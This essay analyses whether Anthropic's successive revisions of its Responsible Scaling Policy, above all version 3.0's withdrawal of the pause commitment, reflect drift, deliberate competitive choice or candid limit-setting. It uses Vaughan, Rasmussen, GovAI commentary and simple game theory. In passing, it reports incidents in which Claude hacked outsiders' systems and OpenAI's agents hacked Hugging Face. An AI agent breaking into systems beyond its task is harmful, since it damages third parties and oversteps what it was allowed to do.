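Suppose each revision of a company's commitments removes 10 per cent of its remaining margin, and a reviewer will tolerate a loss of up to 25 per cent. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before never objects, even though the company has lost more than half its margin after eight revisions. A reviewer with the same tolerance who always compares with the first version objects at the third revision.

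Anthropic's policy has also had eight revisions, but some gave up a lot, others gave up almost nothing, and version 3.2 tightened oversight. Tightening makes a large difference to the total. If six revisions in the example had each cut the margin by 10 per cent and the other two had each raised it by 10 per cent, the company would still have 64 per cent of its original margin. With four cuts and four increases, it would have 96 per cent.

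Nobody can measure the real margin in this way. The first version is also an imperfect standard, because its authors may have been too cautious about some dangers and unaware of others. Anthropic points out that in September 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A rule that left plenty of room for error with a chatbot might leave very little with an agent, even if its wording stayed the same. So a good reviewer would compare a new rule with the reasons for the original one and check whether those reasons still hold for current models.

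Much of Anthropic's disclosure, including its redlines and changelog, leads readers to compare each version with the one before. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, each Risk Report must also discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, and the company should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not "significantly increase the level of risk". Each increase in a series could be small enough to satisfy that rule, even if together they raised the risk significantly.

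However, the same policy requires a check that doesn't depend on the previous version. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and state whether it has crossed any of its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends for the whole industry. If staff estimate this risk honestly and accurately, they should notice when the total is dangerous, however small the steps that led to it. The industry recommendations are a less stable reference point because Anthropic expects them to "evolve significantly".

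### How an earlier relaxation can make a later one look smaller

Anthropic's pause commitment shows how a baseline can move. In 2024 the company widened its 2023 emergency exception to cover ordinary competitors, and in 2026 it dropped the commitment.

GovAI worried that this last change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But it was less concerned than some other critics, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because the commitment "has always been conditional". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the day version 3.0 came out. He wrote that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

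Both were right that the company had never promised to pause unconditionally. But GovAI's own footnote shows how narrow the 2023 exception was. The promise that version 3.0 removed had been much harder to escape under the 2023 policy than under the 2025 policy, which already allowed Anthropic to set it aside because of an ordinary competitor. The 2024 footnote therefore made the 2026 change look smaller, as one would expect if the drift view were right.

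This is only one commitment, and the earlier wording was public all along. GovAI quoted it, so anyone could make the longer comparison.

### When each company's limit depends on its rivals

The same problem can arise across companies. Suppose companies A, B and C each have safeguards worth 100 points on an imaginary scale, and company D releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 60. Company A, which has a competitor clause like OpenAI's, confirms that the risks have changed, announces an adjustment and lowers its safeguards to 70, which is still more protective than D's. Company B points out that neither A nor D now has safeguards equivalent to its own, and lowers its safeguards to 65. Company C does the same.

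Three companies have now given up about a third of their protection. Each published its decision, followed its own rules and stayed above the weakest developer. If D later drops to 40, all three can reduce their protection again. A reader who followed only one company would see a couple of modest, well-explained changes.

This sequence is hypothetical, and real competitor clauses can also raise safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that they are all careful. But the conditions for raising safeguards are much harder to meet than the conditions for lowering them. A single careless developer can be enough to let OpenAI consider lowering its requirements and to release Anthropic from its duty to match the others. A secretive competitor could also release Anthropic from that duty, since the company would lack the evidence that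 triggers it.

The departments in Rasmussen's ferry example had a similar problem, except that they couldn't easily see each other's decisions. AI companies can read each other's frameworks, but no one is responsible for the combined effect of their decisions. OpenAI's clause requires it to assess whether its own adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Every company could honestly answer no to that question while the industry became less careful.

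Anthropic's Risk Reports must sometimes compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. But the company can only describe the total risk, because it can't control what its competitors do. Version 3.0 suggests that the best solution would probably be for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Companies could also reach the same result by imitation, as GovAI feared. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they might copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

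### An objection from the size of version 3.0

Vaughan thought the gradual build-up of O-ring damage was an important reason NASA's engineers accepted it. She wrote that if all the changes had come at once, the engineers would have had strong, clear signals that might have made them question whether the risk was acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came all at once. Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite and said in the introduction that its approach had changed. Karnofsky predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, and it did. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Anthropic was right to abandon an "obviously unworkable" policy, but that people should hold it accountable for breaking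 its promises.

Anthropic also could have relaxed its policy less visibly, by keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It considered this option but rejected it because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. An organisation that was drifting would be more likely to redefine the standard without noticing.

One reply from supporters of the drift view is that a big change can distract readers from smaller ones. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as a capability it was still assessing. GovAI found no explanation for these removals in the new policy. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as thinking these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. But critics who were arguing about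 the pause commitment could easily have missed the removals.

They could also say that people noticed the broken promise rather than the danger. This is true of some critics, who wrote mainly about trust, but GovAI said directly that dropping the commitment made unacceptable risks more likely.

A better reply is that Anthropic knew it was giving up a promise but did not think it was giving up safety. If Anthropic is wrong that pausing alone could make the world less safe, it has moved towards danger while sincerely believing otherwise, as NASA's engineers did. But the engineers became confident because flight after flight came back safely. Anthropic's argument was about what competitors would do, and it would have been no stronger or weaker if the company had never released a model. So even if version 3.0 was a mistake, it doesn't look like normalization of deviance.

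The danger of drift may be greater after a large change than during it. Once people get used to version 3.0, they may judge later revisions against it and forget what it replaced. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for the four revisions since then, each small enough to read in one sitting. GovAI's view became more positive as it studied version 3.0. It was probably persuaded by the details, since it gave specific reasons, such as the value of the new Risk Reports, and kept most of its criticisms, though it could in principle have been getting used to the change.

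### Someone did add up the steps

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that Anthropic had done in the previous year and asked what kind of company it was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

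Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly and at length. He regarded the four items about chips, computing power and AI research as ordinary business, defended the two changes to the company's frameworks as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the other three could have gone better. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including supporting California's Senate Bill 53 when regulation was unpopular. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also cited holding back the Mythos model for four months.

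Calvin and Amodei both considered the total, and Amodei said he was proud of the company's strategy "as a whole", but they disagreed about what belonged in it. Calling a step ordinary business may be a sign of normalisation, because people stop counting steps that seem ordinary. It may also be correct, since any company that trains large models has to buy a lot of computing power. The items on the two lists have no common unit, so a reader can't subtract one list from the other to find out whether the company has become safer. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

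Calvin also had no power to stop anything. At NASA, the comparison needed to come from people who could delay a launch. A public tally can prevent drift only if people who can change the company's decisions take it seriously. Amodei's reply suggests that he read the tally carefully, but not that he changed his mind about the policy.

### Could any evidence count against drift?

If hidden and announced changes both count as drift, the theory seems to fit whatever a company does. Someone could even call a tightened rule a temporary pause in a longer trend toward weaker commitments. If no evidence could contradict the theory, it wouldn't help anyone understand AI companies.

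Part of the answer is that drift is a theory about what people believe about the danger, not about secrecy, and evidence of their beliefs can contradict it. NASA's documents led Vaughan to abandon her first explanation of *Challenger*, misconduct, and other documents could have contradicted her second, normalization of deviance. The second would have been wrong if she had found memos in which managers wrote that the boosters were unsafe and that they would launch anyway to protect the budget.

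The same kind of evidence could count against drift at an AI company. Internal papers might show that executives compared a new policy with the first one, estimated how much risk they were adding and accepted it. That would be a deliberate choice, even if it was a bad one. Evidence that a company regularly tightens its rules or stops when the danger grows would also count against drift. Anthropic provided a little such evidence in November 2026, when it declared its AI research threshold met and later paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. Supporters of the drift view should accept that this counts slightly against them. If they dismiss it as a passing exception, they need to say how long a company would have to behave cautiously before they would change their minds.

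Barkett and colleagues have more trouble with awareness. They acknowledge that people in AI safety know far more about these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that some AI companies publicise the risks themselves. They answer that awareness isn't enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. It is plausible, because an engineer who has read about *Challenger* still has deadlines and depends on other teams for information. But if awareness can't count against drift, the word "unrecognised" loses much of its meaning. A more defensible claim would be that people can know about drift in general and still misjudge how far their own organisation has moved.

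Outsiders also lack the documents that would settle the matter. Vaughan had NASA's records because a presidential commission could demand them after the accident. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record of drift exists only after the failure. Someone with access to enough internal records could refute the claim that AI companies are drifting. From published policies alone, an outsider can show that a company has relaxed its promises and that its baseline has moved, but can say much less about whether the people in charge understood what they were giving up.

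## The view that it is a deliberate response to competition

For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, people at the company wrote down what they were giving up and why. They argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals without making the world safer. On this view, Anthropic weighed the disadvantages of keeping its promise while other companies carried on, decided they were too great, and withdrew the promise, so nobody overlooked the change or mistook it for routine.

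### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic's 2023 plan relied on others eventually joining in. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic recalled that it had expected some later safeguards, such as protecting its models from misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that by the time it needed them, the dangers would be clear and governments would help. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would add its own safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act.

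The plan partly worked, since other companies adopted similar frameworks and some states began to require them. But Anthropic's test results were too ambiguous to support a strong public case, and American federal policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. By 2026 the company was approaching requirements that it might not be able to meet alone, and there was little sign of help.

Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause dangerous AI development. In the introduction to version 3.0, it argued that if careful developers paused, they would lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful developers would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that Anthropic hadn't felt it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors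 are blazing ahead".

### What Karnofsky thought was wrong with the old policy

GovAI describes this collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification. But Holden Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change since February 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision was primarily about fixing design flaws. He said that neither a high level of current risk nor a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it.

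Karnofsky thought the policy was flawed because Anthropic had chosen its goals by asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could achieve them. Resisting jailbreaks under ASL-3 was ambitious but turned out to be possible, and he believes the policy made Anthropic's protections stronger. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. He compared this to running a 5K, where he would get a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

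This argument still depends largely on competition. An unachievable safeguard forces a company to revise its policy only if the company is unwilling to pause, and most of Karnofsky's reasons for not pausing concern rivals. He expected a unilateral pause in the current political climate to make Anthropic look deluded and help other developers raise money and recruit. He also thought that a company near the front of the race could argue more credibly for a general slowdown.

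He did not rule out the company pausing alone in future, but he rejected an obligation to do so. He had a private document on the circumstances that might call for such a pause, but very little confidence that he could define them well enough to commit the company in advance.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and has disclosed that he is married to its president and has a financial interest in the company through that marriage. That is a reason to check his arguments, though it doesn't refute them. His essay is still good evidence of deliberation, because he describes alternatives and explains why he rejected them. For example, Anthropic could have waited until the last possible moment, or withheld the new policy until it needed to invoke its exception. He feared that this would teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

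### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how two companies could both relax their commitments while fully aware of the consequences. Each company chooses whether to keep or relax its own commitments but can't control the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
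| **A relaxes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose developer A expects developer B to keep its safety commitments. A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by relaxing them, so it relaxes them. If A expects B to relax its commitments, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by relaxing them, so it still relaxes them. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had kept their commitments. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

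Both companies understand the danger and can see every payoff in the table, so better information about the safety boundary would change neither choice unless it changed the payoffs. This is the main practical difference from drift, where better information could change the decision. If NASA's engineers had seen the correlation between cold and O-ring damage, they would have had the case they needed to stop the launch.

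A penalty can solve the problem. Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any company that relaxes its commitments. If B keeps its commitments, A gets 3 for keeping and 2 for relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 0 for keeping and −1 for relaxing. Keeping is now better for A whatever B does. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough in this table, because relaxing never gains a company more than 1 point.

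Repetition can also help sustain cooperation. Suppose each round has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, and each company keeps its commitments until the other relaxes, then relaxes for good. There are two rounds on average, so a company that keeps its commitments can expect 3 × 2 = 6 points. One that relaxes immediately gets 4 in the first round and can expect 1 more from later rounds, or 5 in total. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and Karnofsky thought it was very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even of the models they use internally.

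Karnofsky also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would prefer that both be careful. A company that is behind might instead prefer a race, which gives it a chance to catch up.

Changing B's payoffs shows why this matters. Suppose B gets 2 when both companies keep their commitments, 3 when both relax them, 5 when only B relaxes and 0 when only B keeps them. B would refuse an agreement to keep the commitments, because it does better when both companies relax. The earlier penalty of 2 wouldn't change B's choice either. With that penalty, B would get 3 for relaxing and 2 for keeping its commitments if A kept its own, and 1 for relaxing and 0 for keeping them if A relaxed. The penalty would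 have to be more than 3, and somebody would have to impose it without B's consent.

If Karnofsky is right about these rivals, coordination is harder than the standard game suggests, and the case for outside enforcement is stronger. He seems to accept at least the point about enforcement, since he wrote that keeping AI safe can't be left to the companies. He also wrote that Anthropic's provisions about competitors mainly signal its intentions, because solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

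### A promise that its author can rewrite

In September 2023, Anthropic's promise to pause was easy to keep because none of its models had reached the thresholds. Keeping it would become harder when a dangerous model was nearly ready and rivals were close behind. Anthropic could then either accept the harm to its business from pausing or accept the harm from changing the policy. A company in this position has a reason to keep its promise only while keeping it would do the company less harm than rewriting it, so the promise is weakest when the public most needs it.

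Karnofsky's essay describes the strict reading of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. This works because the sailors control whether he is released, but Anthropic's leaders could replace the policy themselves, and nobody outside the company could make them keep the old text.

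In July 2024, well before version 3.0, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They argued that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power because training runs cost so much, and that these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that interfere with returns. Even a company whose founders care mainly about safety must therefore behave much like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier.

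The prediction fits what happened to the pause commitment, but Hermle and Leicht's explanation is harder to confirm. Nothing in Anthropic's post or Karnofsky's essay shows that investors demanded the change, though they may not have needed to if the company's leaders already knew that a long pause would hurt its funding. Anthropic also built and kept the ASL-3 safeguards even though they were inconvenient, which counts against the strongest version of the prediction.

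Karnofsky disputed that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, since version 3.0 took about a year of hard work. In game-theoretic terms, that effort is a penalty for revising the policy, as is the embarrassment of being seen to retreat. He thinks the old policy worked mostly because staff knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal, and much less because of the threat of having to stop training. If so, a softer promise might work nearly as well for goals that take weeks of engineering, but it is less likely to work for one that could cost years of revenue.

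The law adds little to the penalty. Gallagher notes that nothing prevents a company from weakening its framework to avoid breaking it, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small. Kahn (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, at which rate it would earn $1 million in about eight minutes.

Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. A rule for every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of complying, and no developer could repeal it for its own convenience. But it would also be harder to correct if it were wrong, and Karnofsky has this worry about binding commitments of any kind. He argued that a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that waste effort or even do harm if the company fails to foresee what safety will require.

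### Was the pause ever a promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, while its defenders replied that it had only published a policy, which it had always been free to change.

The critics can cite Anthropic's 2023 statement, quoted by PC Gamer, that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In the post *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic employee presented scaling policies as the right way to get a pause. A reader later complained that the post blurred the difference between scaling policies as regulation and as voluntary promises, which may explain some of the confusion.

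Other evidence comes from private conversations. In a reply to Karnofsky's essay, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the scaling policy bound the company. The employees were answering a complaint that Anthropic had gone back on an earlier, vaguer assurance about not pushing AI capabilities forward. By the critic's account, they contrasted that assurance with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another reader wrote that people had relied on the policy when making career decisions.

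Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The critic's account is one person's recollection, without names or dates. Karnofsky did concede in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

He says in his defence that he had always thought of the policy as a first version. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and says a large voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. They wanted to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Under METR's original description of such policies, a developer could also carry on despite the danger if it believed that others' progress posed unacceptable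 risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

To use that exception, however, the developer had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment without making that declaration. Karnofsky says that Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, so on his view there was nothing to declare. He also now thinks METR was wrong to expect a clear moment at which a company could raise the alarm, since the evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time.

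Anthropic did reserve the power to revise its policy, as the defenders say, but readers couldn't tell from that which parts might be dropped. Many people reasonably took pausing to be the point of the policy, and the tests and safeguards to be details. If the employees in those conversations were sincere, people inside Anthropic also disagreed about what it had promised, and some were relying on a rule that one of its designers regarded as provisional. This looks more like what happened to Snook's units than like a calculated choice. Each unit relied on others to follow rules that those others no longer followed.

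### The amoral calculator model

The harshest version of the deliberate view is the amoral calculator model, which Vaughan first expected to explain *Challenger*. In this model, managers break a rule when the benefit *B* is greater than *p* × *F*, where *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. A company that could gain $10 million, with a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million fine, expects to lose $5 million in fines, so it breaks the rule. If regulators raise the chance of a fine above 20 per cent, it complies.

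Some well-known cases seem to fit this view. Vaughan mentions executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry who fixed prices knowing it was illegal and harmful. She also describes a Ford Motor Company memo that compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, which had a dangerous flaw, with the cost of the expected accidents. Ford's officials valued a human life at $200,000, found that the redesign would cost more, and kept making the car.

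But in 1998 Vaughan argued that researchers had often assumed the model and seldom tested it. Studies had found that organisations under economic strain break more rules, and readers inferred that the rule-breaking was calculated. Researchers who asked managers about hypothetical offences told them that the conduct was a violation and spelled out its costs and benefits, which managers rarely have in front of them at work. Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public-sector organisations and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

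Grabosky's cases are a reason not to assume that someone planned every bad outcome. Vaughan quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky on critics who "see diabolical plots where there is only drift". But Grabosky's cases are a small sample of public bodies, which don't have shareholders or competitors the way AI companies do. Some of those bodies may also have weighed their decisions carefully without leaving a record. And a low rate of careful weighing elsewhere is weak evidence about a particular case that has good evidence of its own. For version 3.0, the evidence of weighing includes a year of internal work and a long essay about the trade-offs.

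Vaughan's deeper objection concerns how people come to see their choices. She accepted that amoral calculation occurs, but argued that a threat of punishment won't deter people who see nothing wrong in what they are doing. The price-fixing executives knew they were breaking the law, but they were following their industry's norms and didn't regard their conduct as deviant. The Ford officials may have thought their calculations were ordinary good business.

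The penalty in the two-company game changes a company's behaviour only if the company recognises that it is relaxing something. An engineer who mistakes a weaker test for a better one will not compare 2 points with 3. Penalties should therefore deter announced relaxations more than unnoticed ones, because a company that announces a relaxation has already recognised it.

### Why "amoral" may be the wrong word

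Vaughan calls a calculation amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it and it results in intentional wrongdoing or harm. Anthropic's leaders say they are trying to reduce harm. They weigh the danger to the public, and argue that the public would be worse off if the company fell behind.

Whether they are right depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose that if Anthropic paused, other companies' models would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it stayed at the frontier, its research and influence might reduce this to 7 per cent, while its own models added a separate 2 per cent risk. The total would then be 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or about 9 per cent, so Anthropic should carry on. If its research and influence reduced the others' risk only to 9 per cent, the total would be about 11 per cent, and it should stop.

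Changing one guess by two percentage points reverses the answer. Anthropic and the people best placed to make the estimate both have a large financial interest in one answer. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its average competitor can make the same argument, and some of these developers must be wrong in that belief.

"Amoral" is still a poor description of a company that makes this argument sincerely, because the company may be making a moral calculation with a biased estimate of its effect at the frontier. A purely selfish company would also have had some reason to loosen its practice quietly and leave its admired published commitments unchanged, though its staff might have exposed it. Anyone who wants to change a sincere company's behaviour would need to challenge its estimate as well as its incentives, for example by asking what evidence would persuade it that its presence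 at the frontier was doing more harm than good.

### Slowing down in spite of the race

Companies have sometimes slowed down alone, which they would not do if competition left them no choice. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026 after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Kahn. Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

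He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The delay therefore counts against the claim that a company cannot risk losing any time to competitors.

Amodei's delay counts less against Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky objected to promising in advance to stop until safeguards were ready, which could take years. Amodei chose a delay at a time that suited Anthropic. He could estimate its likely cost, and the company could end it without breaking a promise. Companies under competitive pressure may still give up some commercial advantage for safety as long as they control how much.

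Anthropic has also asked for an arrangement that would change the competitive incentives. In June 2026 it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, and said that the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he did not think the call was genuine. Amodei then called for a slowdown in a September essay and wrote the November essay as a sequel, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

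Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". In the game, a company that slows down temporarily without verification gives its rival little reason to follow. A company can also call for coordination while continuing to race, so the call is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because the company gave up time.

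### When a deliberate choice is itself a product of drift

The two-company game takes its payoffs as given, but an AI company's own earlier decisions determine some of them. A developer that has raised billions from investors, signed long contracts for computing power and hired thousands of people will lose much more by pausing than a small laboratory would. Each of those decisions may have seemed reasonable, and perhaps nobody thought of them as decisions about whether the company could still pause.

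Vaughan describes something similar at NASA, where the agency's bargain with Congress over the shuttle's costs created the schedule and budget that made a long halt for tests hard to contemplate years later. She suggests that people's preferences may stay the same while their options narrow. The engineers wanted safe flights throughout, but they saw fewer and fewer realistic ways to achieve them.

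Karnofsky and his colleagues may likewise want low risk as much as they did in 2023, but by 2026 he regarded the old policy's higher requirements as unreasonable for one company acting alone. That can feel like a free and sensible judgement about the world to someone inside the company, though an outsider may see the effect of several years of competition. The industry has also helped create the political climate. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility on government regulation in the same way as Amodei. If AI companies help persuade the public that a pause is unrealistic, they can't treat the lack of support for one as simply a fact about the world.

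Karnofsky's case offers some evidence against drift. He helped to develop the idea of scaling policies before he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and METR's description of them already allowed for a company that continued because others wouldn't stop. His doubts about pausing unilaterally therefore didn't begin with his job there. People who are drifting don't usually go back to their original reasoning and say which parts they now think were mistaken, but he did, and the parts he named included his expectations about tests and political will.

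His explanation of his own views can't settle whether the change was drift, because people often don't know what has shaped their preferences. Vaughan warned that NASA's engineers could not see many of the forces acting on them. His consistency also doesn't show how the rest of the company came to agree with him. Some employees apparently believed in 2023 or 2024 that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and the company withdrew that commitment in 2026. They may have heard good arguments and changed their minds, or they may have become used to working at a company that was not going to pause.

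## The view that announcements keep the safety limit visible

Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundaries of safe operation explicit, show them to the people doing the work, and give those people practice at working near them. He doubted that organisations could prevent accidents by fighting every deviation from a prescribed path. His advice supports the most favourable reading of announced relaxations, that a company publishing each change with its reasons keeps the limit in view and so is less likely to drift past it.

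### Why a nearer limit can be safer

An organisation can also try to improve safety by widening its margins, but Rasmussen expected people to adapt to them. He thought operating "close to known boundaries may be safer than requiring excessive margins", because such margins tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure.

Suppose a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and its owner posts a limit of 10 tonnes. Drivers of 15-tonne trucks cross every day without trouble, so they stop believing the posted limit. Each driver then guesses the real one, and eventually someone guesses 45. A posted limit of 30 tonnes would leave a smaller margin on paper, but drivers would have more reason to believe it.

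The higher levels of Anthropic's old policy were somewhat like the 10-tonne sign. They seemed to require protection against state attackers, which Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide in time without a long pause. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable". Karnofsky warned in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people who have to implement a safeguard they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit.

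He also described confusion about the ASL-3 security standard. Some people thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model's weights, while others thought the company was aiming for less. This disagreement made the limit hard to see even from inside the company. In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, but this also answered the question in writing.

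Rasmussen's advice has two conditions that AI companies may not meet. He was writing about the actual boundary of safe operation, and drivers can safely rely on the 30-tonne sign only because an engineer has worked out what the bridge can carry. He also wanted people to learn to cope at the boundary, which they can do only if they can recover from a mistake. Anthropic's staff can practise on jailbreaks by attacking their own filters and fixing the weaknesses they find, much as a driver can practise skidding in an empty car park, but they cannot practise getting stolen weights back from a foreign government.

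### Candour and its alternatives

GovAI defended version 3.0 by comparing three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the pause commitment and paused whenever its safeguards fell short. It would then have fallen behind other developers.
- It could have kept the commitment and used its competitor clause to go ahead anyway. It would then have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
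- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures such as Risk Reports.

GovAI preferred the last of these, which is what Anthropic did. Relying on the competitor clause would have most resembled NASA's handling of the O-rings, where managers kept a launch constraint in force but waived it before every flight. Readers of Anthropic's policy would still have seen a strong promise, while the company's decisions depended on the exception.

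Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion, though less warmly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanked Anthropic for telling people in advance that it would not keep its promises, and called this "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". He thought a quiet change just before a release would have been especially bad. He also thought that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was mostly releasing models when it found its own arguments reasonable. If so, the revision brought the policy closer to what the company was already doing.

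But he did not think that admitting to a broken promise undid the harm of breaking it. People had relied on Anthropic's commitments, and breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another later. He wrote that this left "no commitments, only statements of intent".

GovAI's comparison leaves out a fourth option, in which Anthropic kept a pause commitment only for the safeguards it believed it could achieve. Anthropic did promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but GovAI notes in a footnote that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even its unilateral commitments. A narrower promise with a definite consequence would have been closer to Rasmussen's advice, because staff would have known where the limit was and what would happen if the company reached it. GovAI suggested less demanding additions, such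 as minimum staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level.

GovAI also worried that people would probably react less strongly to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies the release than they would to a pause. A company that stops work shows that it takes a danger seriously enough to lose money over it. With a report, the limit would still be visible, but people might come to see crossing it as a formality.

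### How a strict threshold can bend the test

A company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the consequences of saying yes can influence the decision. Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thought stopping or slowing could badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

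This kind of pressure can matter even if nobody lies. Suppose that clearing a model that has crossed the threshold does 9 units of harm, and that a false alarm does *C* units. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, a person who weighs the two mistakes will declare it crossed when *p* × 9 is at least (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is at least *C* / (*C* + 9).

| Cost of a false alarm | Probability needed to declare the threshold crossed |
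|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |

A company could apply this rule sincerely and consistently, and readers still couldn't tell what it means by saying that a model "has not crossed the threshold". If the company assigns a loss of 1 unit to a false alarm, the statement means that the model almost certainly hasn't crossed it. If the company assigns a loss of 81 units, the statement means only that it is less than 90 per cent sure that the model has.

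Anthropic's old policy required staff to treat a model as dangerous unless they could show that it was well short of the threshold. That is close to the 10 per cent rule. But at the higher levels a false alarm meant a long pause, which gave people a reason to lean towards the 90 per cent rule.

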